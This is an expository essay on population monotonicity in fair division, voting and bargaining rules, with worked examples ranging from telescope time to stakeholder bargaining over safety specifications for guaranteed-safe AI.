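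If the system could start again after the third arrival, it could give each user 9/19, or 47 per cent, of their main resource. Protecting the first two users leaves user 3 with almost 30 per cent less than that. Dynamic DRF still guarantees every user at least as much as they would get from an equal share of every resource, and nobody can gain by misreporting their needs. A user can envy only those who arrived earlier and have received nothing since that user joined.

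*Dynamic Fair Resource Division* (Vardi, Psomas and Friedman, 2022) studies the division of a single resource that all users value alike. When a user arrives, the system may take resources back from only a few of the others. When a user leaves, nobody else's share may fall. The paper measures fairness by the smallest share as a fraction of an equal share.

Suppose a system has room for three users and can reduce only one user's share at each arrival. If it halves the largest share each time, the first two users get 1/2 each. When the third arrives, the shares become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the smallest is 3/4 of an equal share. Giving the first two users unequal shares of 4/7 and 3/7 is better. When the third arrives, the system halves the larger share, and the shares become 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. The smallest share is then always at least 6/7 of an equal share, however many of the three users are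 present.

| Users whose shares the system may reduce | Smallest share as a fraction of an equal share |
|---|---|
| One per arrival, up to 100 users | 0.727 |
| One per arrival, up to a billion users | 0.721 |
| Five per arrival | about 0.914 |
| One for every 20,000 arrivals | at least 0.1 |

A system can therefore be fairly equal while disturbing few people. These algorithms satisfy the newcomer condition, since nobody already present gains from an arrival. They do not follow the slogan that everybody should contribute, because they take the newcomer's share from whoever has the most. If interruptions are harmful, this seems better than taking a little from everyone. The bounds cover only one resource, so they do not apply to users who need both processor time and memory.

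### Gaining by withdrawing

So far, parties have arrived and left for reasons unrelated to the rule. Thomson (2012), in *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation*, asked whether a party might leave in order to exploit the rule. One party gives up its claim, and the rule divides the goods among the rest. An accomplice who stayed then shares its bundle with the party that left.

In Thomson's example, three parties divide 240 units of each of two goods equally and then trade in a market. Each cell gives the amounts of the two goods.

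| Party | All three take part | Party 2 withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 and 86.7 | 101.25 and 195 |
| 2 | 10 and 103.3 | |
| 3 | 170 and 50 | 138.75 and 45 |

When all three parties take part, parties 1 and 2 together get 70 units of the first good and 190 of the second. If party 2 withdraws, party 1 alone gets more of each good than the two got together. Party 1 can then give party 2 a better bundle than before and still gain. Party 3 ends up with less of both goods, even though it has one fewer competitor.

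Such a scheme cannot succeed under an efficient rule that satisfies the newcomer condition (population monotonicity). If the two conspirators gained and nobody else lost, the original division would not have been efficient. So someone else must lose when party 2 leaves, which the condition forbids. The Nash solution is immune for this reason when values are additive. This is a reason besides solidarity to want the condition whenever parties can make side deals that the arbitrator cannot see.

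Traders who own their goods have other ways to gain. In another of Thomson's examples, two traders each start with 100 units of each of two goods, and a third starts with 140 of each. The first two both sell the first good. If one of them stays out of the market, the price of that good doubles relative to the other. The two then share what they have, which comes to 157.5 units of the first good and 285 of the second, instead of the 120 and 280 they would have if both traded. Traders can also gain by pooling their goods under one name, or by lending some to a guest who trades on their behalf.

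Thomson found only one scheme of this sort that fails in an ordinary market. In this scheme, a trader privately gives someone else exactly what that person would have obtained in the market, and then trades alone. What the trader gives has the same market value as what the trader receives in return, so prices do not change and the trader gains nothing. But two traders who do this together may be able to shift prices in their favour.

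## Shared decisions and whether numbers should count

When C gets a night on a telescope, nobody else can use that night. In a shared decision, one outcome applies to everyone, so a newcomer uses up nothing and may even want the same outcome as someone already present.

Suppose groups A and B run a survey camera whose images go to every group. Each night the camera uses either a red or a blue filter. A can use only red images and B only blue ones, so each group's utility is the fraction of nights that produce images it can use. If the groups cannot agree, the camera stays off. All three rules give each filter half the nights.

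Group C then joins and also needs red images. The Nash solution raises the red share from 1/2 to 2/3. If m groups want red and only B wants blue, the product of the groups' utilities at a red share of r is rᵐ(1 − r), which is largest at r = m/(m + 1). If 99 groups want red, B gets one night in a hundred. The egalitarian solution keeps the split at one half however large m is, because equal payoffs require r = 1 − r. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does the same, because every group's ideal utility is 1.

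With C present, the feasible set is x + y ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1, as in the two-telescope example, so the rules must select the same outcomes. But the Nash outcome can no longer be defended on the grounds that B uses two telescopes at once, because here B takes no more of the camera's time than A does. C's arrival changes only the number of groups that each blue night disappoints, from one to two.

### Why numbers cannot count

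Any rule that satisfies anonymity, weak Pareto optimality and population monotonicity must give each filter half the nights, even if a million groups want red and only B wants blue.

1. Take A and B alone. They are in identical positions, so each gets 1/2.
2. Add the other red groups. They bring no resources, so neither A nor B may now get more than 1/2.
3. The same is true of every other red group, since each would get 1/2 if it faced B alone. So nobody in the full group gets more than 1/2.
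4. If B got less than 1/2, say 0.4, then 55 per cent red nights and 45 per cent blue would be better for everyone. Weak Pareto optimality rules this out, so B gets exactly 1/2.
5. The red groups are interchangeable, so by anonymity they all get the same amount. If that were less than 1/2, some nights would go unused, and splitting them between the two filters would make everyone better off. So they get 1/2 too.

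The same proof works with several groups on the blue side. It does not use scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives or continuity, so it excludes every rule whose outcome in this problem depends on the number of people on each side, not just the Nash solution.

A bargaining solution depends only on utilities, so it treats red and blue alike. A rule that also took account of the colours might use red on 60 per cent of nights whenever the groups disagree. This rule would also satisfy the newcomer condition and ignore numbers. Gordon (2006), in *Public Decisions*, shows that the pattern is general. When a changing population chooses from a fixed set of options, solidarity and some weak additional requirements make the choice depend only on which preferences are present, not on how many people hold each one. These requirements also imply that there is a status quo, an option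 that nobody ever prefers to the one selected.

### Target rules

Economists have worked out the consequences in most detail for *single-peaked* preferences, where each person has a favorite point on a line and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Thomson (1999), in *Welfare-domination under preference-replacement*, gives the examples of a town dividing its budget between libraries and roads, and of several communities choosing where to build a shared hospital.

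Suppose the groups must choose one exposure time for the camera, between 0 and 100 seconds. An efficient choice lies between the shortest and the longest of the groups' best times, since every group would prefer the nearest end of that range to a time outside it. A *target rule* fixes a target in advance, say 60 seconds. It selects the target if that is efficient, and otherwise whichever group's best time is closest to it. The table compares this with choosing the median of the best times.

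| Groups' best times | Target rule | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 40, 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 30, 40, 50, 80, 90 | 60 | 50 |
| 30, 40, 50, 80, 90, 90, 90 | 60 | 80 |

When the groups at 80 and 90 arrive, the target rule's choice moves from 50 to 60, and all three original groups lose. The median moves from 40 to 50, which helps the group at 50 and hurts the group at 30. When two more groups arrive at 90, the target rule's choice stays at 60, while the median moves to 80.

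According to De, Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference*, Ching and Thomson (1993) proved in *Population-Monotonic Solutions in Public Good Economies with Single-Peaked Preferences* that target rules are the only efficient rules that satisfy population monotonicity here. In this literature, a rule is population monotonic if a newcomer's arrival moves all the original parties' welfare in the same direction. For an efficient rule, this again means that none of them gains.

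A short argument shows where the target comes from.

1. Suppose that only two groups are present, with best times of 0 and 100. The rule selects some time between them. Call it the target, and suppose it is 60.
2. Add any other groups. Moving away from 60 would help one of the two extreme groups and hurt the other, so the choice stays at 60.
3. Now let the two extreme groups leave. Those who remain must all gain or all lose, and an efficient rule cannot make them all worse off. Each of them therefore likes the new choice at least as much as 60.
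4. If the remaining groups' best times lie on both sides of 60, say at 30 and 80, the choice has to stay at 60. A shorter time would be worse for the second group and a longer one worse for the first.
5. If their best times are 30 and 40, the choice lies somewhere between them. Add a third group whose best time is also 40, but which prefers 60 to anything below 39. Its arrival cannot change the choice, because any move between 30 and 40 would help one of the original two and hurt the other. By step 3, the third group must like the choice at least as much as 60, so the choice is at least 39. The same argument works for 39.9 and for every other time below 40, so the choice is 40.

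Whoever sets the target therefore has great power, and so does a lone dissenter. If a hundred groups all want 80 seconds, the rule selects 80. If one group that wants 20 then joins, the rule selects 60, and it would still select 60 if another thousand groups that want 80 joined.

A rule can be less rigid if it can leave several options open. Klaus and Protopapas (2020), in *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences*, study rules that select a set of points, such as a list of candidate sites for a hospital. They assume people compare sets by their best and worst points. The target can then be an interval, for example 50 to 70 seconds, and the rule selects whatever part of the interval is efficient. With best times of 30 and 60, it would select everything from 50 to 60. Still, only the shortest and longest best times matter, not how many groups hold them.

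With just two options and no way to share the time, the condition is even more restrictive. Once two people disagree, changing the choice would help one and hurt the other, so no newcomer can change it. Klaus and Protopapas report that Harless characterized the rules that satisfy it in this setting. The efficient ones select a fixed default unless everyone who has a preference prefers the other option, so one person who prefers the default can keep it in place against a million who don't. Majority voting violates the condition because two new voters can turn a 2–1 majority into a 2–3 minority, which helps the original dissenter and hurts the other two.

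Klaus and Protopapas cite a 2007 result by Gordon that no efficient rule satisfies the condition when the options lie on a circle, like the possible hours for a daily event.

### Recruits and duplicates

A practical advantage of ignoring numbers is that nobody can gain by registering extra parties. Under the Nash solution, A could raise the red share from 1/2 to 2/3 by registering a second group with the same needs, and to 3/4 by registering a third. B could respond by registering duplicates of its own. If each side ended up with ten groups, the split would return to 1/2 and both would have wasted their effort. Even without deception, the outcome would depend on whether the list of parties, such as the stakeholders for an AI system, counted an organization once or counted each of its departments.

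Population monotonicity removes this incentive directly, because it prevents A from gaining from an extra registration, whatever preferences A invents for it.

The same conclusion also follows without any appeal to solidarity. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, start from two requirements on voting. *False-name-proofness* means that no voter gains by casting the same vote again under another name. *Participation* means that no voter does better by abstaining. Suppose a second vote identical to A's changes the result. If A prefers the new result, A has a reason to cast that vote under a false name. If A prefers the old result, a real second voter with A's preferences would have done better to abstain. So if A is never indifferent between two different results, adding any number of votes identical to A's changes nothing.

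Bonifacio and Fioravanti also prove that if voters may rank the options in any order, no such rule can treat all the options alike. With one vote for red and one for blue, for example, a rule that must select a single option has to favour one of them. Allowing chance removes this obstacle, but the result still doesn't depend on how many voters support each option. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, considers rules that use chance, treat all options alike, and ensure that no voter gains from abstaining or from casting extra votes, which may differ from their own. Each such rule has a fixed probability, possibly zero, of picking an option at random from all of them. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If all the voters prefer the same one, the rule selects it, and if not, it flips a fair coin between the two. When there are only two options and the voters disagree, each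 option therefore has a probability of one half, which is the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome for the camera.

Recruiting can be as effective as inventing voters, particularly when some people do not care about the outcome. Suppose two groups have best exposure times of 40 and 90, and the rule selects the median, taking the shorter of the two middle times when the number of groups is even. The rule then selects 40. If a third group that is indifferent claims to want 90 as a favour to the second, the choice becomes 90 and the third group is no worse off. De and colleagues show that, with three or more people, some of whom may be indifferent, again only target rules prevent all such deals between pairs. They assume only that every point on the line is the outcome in some situation. The rule also needs a default for cases where nobody has a preference.

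These protections depend on the decision being shared. If A registers twice when the groups are dividing nights on a single telescope, each registration gets a third of the nights under all three rules, so A gets two thirds. This satisfies population monotonicity because A's first registration gets less than before, even though A gains overall. Population monotonicity therefore does not make it safe to skip identity checks when parties divide goods.

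Nor does the threat of duplicates always require ignoring numbers. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, point out that earlier results implicitly assumed that extra votes cost nothing. With a cost and two options, the most responsive rule that still deters duplicates becomes almost certain to select the majority's choice as the electorate grows. In the camera example, if m groups want red and b want blue, one more red registration raises the red share under the Nash solution by

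b/((m + b)(m + b + 1)),

which is never more than 1/6. A group acting alone would therefore not bother to register a duplicate if this cost it more than a sixth of the value of having its filter every night. But a genuine newcomer on the red side gains exactly as much from joining as a duplicate would add. The cost must therefore fall on fakes and not on real parties, as the effort of forging an identity does.

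### Should the numbers count?

Ignoring numbers is hardest to accept when lives are at stake. Suppose six people are in danger, and a rescuer can save either five of them or the sixth. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denied that the rescuer must save the five and suggested flipping a coin to give each person an equal chance to survive. Each outcome is better for the people it saves, but Taurek doubted that either is better in itself. He would also flip a coin if the choice were between one person and fifty.

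If we measure each person's utility by their chance of survival, this is the camera problem with five parties on one side. The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions match Taurek's view. The Nash solution is a lottery that picks one of the six at random and saves that person's group. *Save the Five*, a reply to Taurek, attributes this lottery to Timmerman (2010).

| Method | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Average number saved |
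|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (egalitarian, Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Random draw (Nash) | 5/6 | 1/6 | 4.3 |
| Always save the five | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Many people would find even the Nash lottery too generous to the one, but asserting that five lives matter more than one begs the question against Taurek. *Save the Five* tries to avoid this by starting from a premise his followers can accept: a rescuer who can raise someone's chance of survival without affecting the others ought to do so.

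Suppose a die roll has put one of the six people on a small island and the other five on a bigger one, but nobody knows the result. Suppose also that the rescuer could choose, for each person separately, whether to save them only if their number came up or only if it did not. The second choice gives that person a 5/6 chance instead of 1/6 and affects nobody else, so the premise requires it. Making the second choice for all six means sending the ship to the bigger island, so the rescuer should save the five.

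Taurek saw no objection to a policy of saving the greater number if everyone with a claim to a rescue ship had agreed to it before knowing where they would be, because it gives each of them the best chance of being saved. He could reply that the case is different once everyone knows who is where, since the person who is alone then has nothing to gain from the policy. *Save the Five* argues that this reply does not rescue his view in the cases he meant it for, where the people in danger are strangers to the rescuer.

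The bargaining solutions give the same answer. If the six bargain before they know their positions, they all want the ship to go to the bigger island, and all three rules send it there. Numbers then count even under equal gains, because they affect each person's prospects. How much this helps with the camera depends on whether the groups' needs change. If each group is as likely to need red as blue in any given year, all would agree in advance to use the filter that most groups need. But if B will always need blue, it has no reason to accept that policy. The argument for counting numbers is therefore weakest for permanent minorities, who also most need protection from a majority.

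Other critics have looked for faults in the coin flip. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, rejects the assumption that a rescuer must either always save the greater number or ignore numbers and toss a coin. On this intermediate view, numbers matter, but the rescuer need not always save the larger group. The Nash lottery is one way to apply this view. It would probably not satisfy Taurek, since it still lets gains to several people outweigh a loss to one, though without comparing the sizes of their gains.

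### What would B's sacrifice be for?

Thomson originally argued for population monotonicity on the grounds that if supporting a newcomer takes sacrifices, everybody should contribute. When C joins A on the red side, C gets as many useful images as A from the first night without anybody giving anything up. The argument therefore gives no reason to change the split, but it also does not show that changing it would be wrong.

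The difference depends on whether the newcomer competes with the existing parties, and C does not compete with A. It does not depend on whether the supply is fixed. In a case of Taurek's that Lawlor describes, a rescuer has a limited amount of a drug, all of which David needs, while each of five others needs only a fifth. If David and one of the five are present first, the remaining four could be treated with what that one person would leave. They use up some of the drug but take nothing from anyone on their own side.

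Thomson's more general replacement principle, that everyone's welfare should move in the same direction, still applies. When C arrived, A gained red nights and B lost them, though neither had done anything to deserve the change. But the principle restricts shared decisions much more than it restricts the division of goods. Parties dividing goods can all give something up when a newcomer arrives. When A and B want opposite things, every change in the split helps one and hurts the other, so the principle forbids any response. Yet one could reasonably think that a group's decision should respond when its membership changes from one party on each side to a million against one.

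The original argument does apply if C wants something new. Suppose C needs a green filter. All three rules then give each filter a third of the nights, so A and B each give up a sixth of all nights to C. If D then arrives and also needs green, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions change nothing. The Nash solution gives green half the nights and the other filters a quarter each. A and B lose equally, but D would have done as well as C without their loss, and C gains from it.

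A defender of the Nash solution can reply that the groups do share something scarce, which is control over the camera. In these examples, the Nash solution in effect gives each group an equal number of nights and lets it choose the filter. When C joins on the red side, A and B each go from controlling half the nights to a third, so they give up equal amounts of control to C. A has more red nights than before only because C also chooses red. Under an even split between the two sides, B still controls half the nights, while A and C control a quarter each, so all of C's control comes from A. Whether the Nash solution violates solidarity here therefore depends on whether the parties should share the burden in utility or in control.

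## Adding a stakeholder to an AI safety specification

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches, set out by David Dalrymple and colleagues in 2024, that aim to prove an AI system safe instead of only testing it. Each approach has three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world. The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this family of approaches in its research agenda, along with work on balancing stakeholders' competing preferences.

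Suppose a developer wants an AI system to control an electricity grid. The world model describes how the grid responds to the system's commands, and the specification limits the yearly probability of a major blackout. A proof can show that the system meets this limit, but not what the limit should be. A stricter limit makes blackouts less likely but requires paying for more spare capacity.

There is only one grid, so the specification is a shared decision, and the regulator cannot have a strict limit while the developer has a lax one. A newcomer who wants the same limit as the regulator takes nothing from the regulator, just as a second group that needed red images took nothing from the first.

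### A regulator, a developer and an insurer

Suppose the regulator values a strict specification at 100 and a lax one at 0, and the developer values them at 0 and 50. If they cannot agree, there is no system and both get 0. They can also agree on a mixture, in which the system follows the strict specification on a fraction p of days and the lax one on the rest. The regulator then gets 100p and the developer gets 50(1 − p).

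*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) gives a similar example, in which 90 per cent of traffic goes to a high-performance, high-risk model and 10 per cent to a more robust one. It notes that a mixture may satisfy every stakeholder when no single option does. This assumes that stakeholders care only about averages. A regulator who thinks that no number of strict days can make up for a lax one would reject that assumption.

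An insurer then joins, which values the strict specification at 80 and the lax one at 0. It brings no new resources.

| Rule | Strict share p | Regulator | Developer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 1/3 → 5/13 | 33.3 → 38.5 | 33.3 → 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 1/2 → 1/2 | 50 → 50 | 25 → 25 | 40 |
| Nash | 1/2 → 2/3 | 50 → 66.7 | 25 → 16.7 | 53.3 |

The Nash solution maximizes the product of utilities, which is proportional to p(1 − p) before the insurer joins and to p²(1 − p) afterwards. The strict share p therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the regulator gains and the developer loses.

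The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its ideal utility. The regulator's fraction is p and the developer's is 1 − p, so p is 1/2. The insurer's fraction is also p, so p stays at 1/2 when the insurer joins.

The egalitarian solution initially sets 100p = 50(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. When the insurer joins, it always gets less than the regulator, so the smallest gain is largest when 80p = 50(1 − p), or p = 5/13. This guaranteed minimum falls from 33.3 to 30.8, as population monotonicity requires, but the regulator's gain rises to 38.5. With free disposal, the regulator would also get 30.8. That is impossible here because anything that lowers the regulator's utility also lowers the insurer's.

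Preventing the regulator's gain would harm the newcomer, as it did in the case of the survey camera that no one could switch off. If the regulator got no more than before, the insurer would get at most 26.7, which is less than anyone gets at 5/13.

If the parties could pay each other, transferring utility one for one, the regulator and developer would adopt the strict specification every day, for a total of 100, and all three rules would give them 50 each. Adding the insurer would raise the total to 180, and each party would get 60. Both original parties would gain, but this does not violate the newcomer condition, because the insurer's willingness to pay is a new resource.

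### If the insurer leaves

If the insurer gives up its claim, the strict share returns to its earlier value. Under the Nash solution, the regulator falls from 66.7 to 50, so it has a reason to object, while the developer rises from 16.7 to 25. Under the egalitarian solution, the regulator falls from 38.5 to 33.3 and the developer rises from 30.8 to 33.3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, neither gains or loses.

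Suppose instead that the insurer leaves, but a clause in its existing policies still requires that the strict share never fall below the level the three parties agreed on. The Nash and egalitarian solutions then keep the share at that level, since each would otherwise lower it.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution raises the strict share from 1/2 to 2/3, just as it moved nights from B to A when C left with its share guaranteed in the two-telescope example. The clause halves the developer's ideal utility, the most it could get, from 50 to 25, so the developer should object to the clause. An arbitrator could avoid this by calculating the ideal utility as if the clause did not exist, but the rule does not determine which constraints to ignore.

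### What happens without an agreement

In the example, the developer needs the regulator's approval to operate the system. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that, in practice, each company developing the most advanced AI models has written its own safety thresholds, with limited justification, and that these thresholds differ in scope, detail and the kinds of risk they cover.

Suppose the grid developer can also go ahead alone, under its own safety policy, and that doing so would be worth 10 to the regulator, 30 to the developer and 8 to the insurer. These amounts become the disagreement point, and the rules compare gains above them. The table shows the strict share before and after the insurer joins.

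| Without an agreement | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no system | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.67 |
| The developer goes ahead alone | 0.20 → 0.22 | 0.25 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.30 |

Every share in the bottom row is lower than every share in the top row. In this example, whether the developer needs permission matters more than which rule the arbitrator uses or whether the insurer takes part.

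The choice of disagreement point can also determine whether a rule satisfies the newcomer condition. Choo and colleagues note that stakeholders commonly judge a proposal against the system already in use. Suppose the regulator and developer have agreed on a strict share of 1/2, which stays in force unless all three parties agree to change it. No change can help the insurer without hurting the developer, so all three rules keep the share at 1/2. Nobody gains from the insurer's arrival, but the insurer has no influence on the share.

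*A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple's forum post about how the guaranteed-safe approach might work, uses a different baseline. It suggests accepting different models and specifications from all stakeholders, then looking for a Nash solution relative to a "random dictator", a lottery that picks one stakeholder to decide alone. With only the regulator and developer present, this lottery gives a strict share of 1/2. No other mixture is better for both, so any rule that leaves neither worse off than the baseline must select it. When the insurer joins, two of the three possible dictators would choose the strict specification, so the baseline rises to 2/3. The regulator now gains under all three rules, including the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because the disagreement point already reflects how many stakeholders favour each specification.

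A reader's comment on the post raises a more serious objection, that a few people who want to hurt others could dominate the bargaining. Suppose there are a thousand stakeholders, and one of them would, if made dictator, order the AI system to inflict a loss of a million units on each of the others. Each of the others then faces an expected loss of 1,000 if the talks fail, and could rationally accept an agreement almost that bad. The threat grows with the system's power, but disappears if the baseline is having no system.

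### Who would propose or resist a newcomer?

Because the number of parties on each side affects the outcome under the Nash solution, the regulator would want to add insurers, hospitals and consumer groups, and the developer would want to add its suppliers and trade association. Each side would also have a reason to challenge the other's nominees.

Weights could remove this incentive. If the regulator and insurer each count as half a party, the product becomes p^½ × p^½ × (1 − p), and the strict share stays at 1/2. But then somebody has to decide which organizations represent the same interest. An insurer that wants almost the same specification as the regulator could argue that it deserves a full weight.

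Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue for setting such weights democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers. They count everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder, which often includes the general public. Under the Nash solution, a council that set the weights would in effect choose the strict share.

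Because a negotiation cannot include everyone, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a representative sample or letting stakeholders elect representatives. A sample must include the right number of members from each side for the Nash solution, but only one from each side for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Leaving out a side can still change the Kalai–Smorodinsky result completely, as the group that needed a green filter showed.

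Under the egalitarian solution, the regulator's most useful ally is one that hardly benefits from the strict specification. If the insurer valued it at 10 instead of 80, the strict share would rise to 5/6, because the insurer would need many more strict days to match the developer's gain. The regulator would get 83.3, and the other two would get 8.3 each. If the developer then found an ally that valued the lax specification at only 10, the share would return to 1/2. Adding an ally changes the share only if that ally benefits less than everyone already on its side.

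Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) calls these tactics manipulation of "standing", meaning who counts as a member of society. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* distinguishes this from manipulating how people's values are measured and how they are combined. System designers could use any of the three to get the result they want while appearing to defer to the public.

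Baum does not think all such manipulation is bad, and cites the campaign for women's right to vote as an example of good manipulation. This limits what we can conclude from the regulator's gain under the Nash solution. The regulator may nominate the insurer for selfish reasons, but if the insurer would have to pay for blackouts, it has a claim to take part regardless of who benefits. Population monotonicity removes one bad motive for including or excluding parties, but does not determine who should be included.

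### Eliciting utilities and options

Baum's concern about measurement applies most directly to the egalitarian solution, because a party can gain by understating its utilities, as group A could with the telescope. Before the insurer joins, the developer could raise its true utility from 33.3 to 40 by claiming that the lax specification is worth 25 to it instead of 50. Using this rule for safety specifications therefore requires a measure that the parties cannot make up, such as expected financial loss.

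The outcome under all three rules depends on which options are available. Suppose the regulator and developer also have a compromise specification, worth 70 to the regulator and 35 to the developer. The developer then proposes an unrestricted system, which it values at 70 and the regulator values at 0. The table lists the regulator's utility first, then the developer's.

| Rule | Without the unrestricted option | With it |
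|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (41.2, 41.2) | (46.7, 46.7) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (70, 35) | (58.3, 40.8) |
| Nash | (70, 35) | (70, 35) |

Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the developer gains at the regulator's expense by raising its own ideal utility, and the outcome uses the unrestricted system on one day in six. The egalitarian solution also uses the new option, but both parties gain. The Nash solution still selects the compromise, though extreme proposals can change its outcome. If the developer valued the unrestricted system at 100, the Nash outcome would be (53.8, 50).

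The disagreement point can block some of these proposals. If the regulator valued the unrestricted system at −200, none of the three outcomes would change, because every mixture that the regulator preferred to no system would be matched or beaten by a mixture of the original options. This protection depends on a tolerable alternative to agreement. If the disagreement point were a random dictator, the developer could impose the unrestricted system half the time when talks failed, and the regulator would accept much worse terms to avoid that risk.

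### Verifying the system again

A proof of safety holds for a particular system, specification and world model, so an old proof may not be enough after the list of stakeholders changes. Suppose the parties replace the mixture with a single limit on the yearly probability of a major blackout. The strict limit is 1 in 1,000, the lax limit is 10 in 1,000, and each party values the limits in between as it valued the corresponding mixtures.

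| Rule | Limit per 1,000 before the insurer joins | Limit after it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 7 | 6.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Nash | 5.5 | 4 |

Under the Nash solution, the developer would need a new proof when the insurer joined, and perhaps a new controller, because a proof that the risk is below 5.5 does not show that it is below 4. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the old proof would still be enough. If the insurer later left, any proof for the stricter limit would also cover the looser one, but the developer would need another proof if it wanted to save money by using a riskier controller.

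If the newcomer wants something different, more verification may be needed under all three rules. A hospital might ask for a guarantee that its own supply never fails for more than a minute. The verifier would then have to prove a new property, even if the blackout limit stayed the same. A newcomer might also dispute the world model. If it expects more severe storms, for example, a proof based on the old model would not cover them.

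Better software could reduce the work these changes require. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Ammann proposes a database that stores models, specifications and proofs together, tracks versions, and checks new facts without rechecking everything else. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists a related approach, building systems from individually verified components.

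Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the work of finding proofs, while people concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions behind them. Each new specification would therefore need human attention, even if a computer could find the proof in minutes. A rule that leaves the specification unchanged when a newcomer repeats an existing demand saves people this work, much as computing clusters benefit from rules that interrupt few users. An alternative is to admit new stakeholders only at scheduled reviews, though a newcomer facing a serious risk might have to wait.

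### Bargaining rules in current AI research

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. One question it posed was which voting or bargaining methods could best handle irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals and tolerance of risk. According to the programme's web page, ARIA is funding six teams to work on this and other social aspects of the technology.

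The £59 million programme has since changed direction. Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than ARIA expected and that early international agreement on using verified "gatekeeper" systems became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. The new plan still calls for "quantitative bargaining solutions", including ones that work when stakeholders' preferences are only partly known, but it does not favour any particular rule.

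ASPAI, one of the funded teams, is led by Markus Brill and works on combining people's views about acceptable risks into specifications. Some of its recent research uses approval and veto instead of bargaining. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) asks which options a society should permit, leaving the final choice among them for later. Each voter ranks the options and says which are acceptable. Under one of the paper's rules, the disapproval veto core, a group can block an option that none of its members accepts if they all prefer enough of the other options to it. A group with half the voters must prefer more than half of the options, and a group with two thirds must prefer more than one third.

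We can apply this rule to the grid by treating every strict share between 0 and 1 as an option. If no party finds any share acceptable, the regulator blocks everything below 1/2 and the developer blocks everything above it, so only 1/2 remains. When the insurer joins, it and the regulator together block everything below 2/3, and the developer alone can block only shares above 2/3. The outcome moves to 2/3, as under the Nash solution, and the regulator gains.

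Approvals can weaken this effect. Suppose the regulator approves every share of at least 1/2, the developer approves every share of at most 1/2, and the insurer approves none. The rule permits only 1/2 before the insurer joins and any share from 1/2 to 2/3 afterwards. The old agreement remains available, but whoever makes the final choice decides whether the regulator gains. Dong and colleagues define their model for a fixed set of voters and do not treat minority protection as a question about newcomers.

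Choo and colleagues look for a mixture that meets every stakeholder's minimum standard. Their method proposes a mixture, asks stakeholders whether they accept it, and investigates a stakeholder's standard in detail only if that stakeholder rejects the mixture. A newcomer who accepts the current mixture therefore does not change it, even if they would prefer a different one.

One of their examples has three options and three stakeholders. The first two stakeholders would accept the second option on its own, which gives them utilities of 0.6 and 1, but the third would reject it. Choo and colleagues give a mixture that all three accept, which raises the first stakeholder's utility to 0.64 and lowers the second's to 0.725. If the third stakeholder had arrived later, this change would have violated population monotonicity. Using the second option three quarters of the time and each of the others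 one eighth of the time would avoid the violation. All three would accept this mixture too, and it gives the first two 0.6 and 0.84. Requiring unanimous acceptance does not determine which of these mixtures to use.

The Nash solution is a common choice elsewhere in AI research. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should approximate the agreement that everyone affected would reach under ideal conditions. They suggest measuring an agreement's quality by the product of everyone's gains over not cooperating. An AI system would then choose the method, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, with the highest expected product after a deduction for the resources it uses.

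The Nash solution does not depend on the units of utility, but subtracting a cost from the product makes them matter. In the grid example, the product rises from 1,250 to about 59,300 when the insurer joins, so careful bargaining appears to become far more valuable. If we divide all the utilities by 100, the product falls from 0.125 to about 0.059, and careful bargaining appears to become less valuable. Unless we rescale the cost of a method when the number of parties changes, adding a stakeholder could alter how carefully the system considers everyone's interests.

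Other researchers use the Nash solution for more technical purposes. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) trains AI negotiators to propose Nash outcomes, because models trained on human negotiations often waste most of the possible gains. *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) scores possible compromises by a product of the parties' utilities. *Fairness-Aware Meta-Learning via Nash Bargaining* uses the solution when improving a model for one part of the population would make it worse for another. There, dividing one subgroup into two with the same interests would generally shift the model further in their favour, so the result can depend on how researchers define the subgroups.

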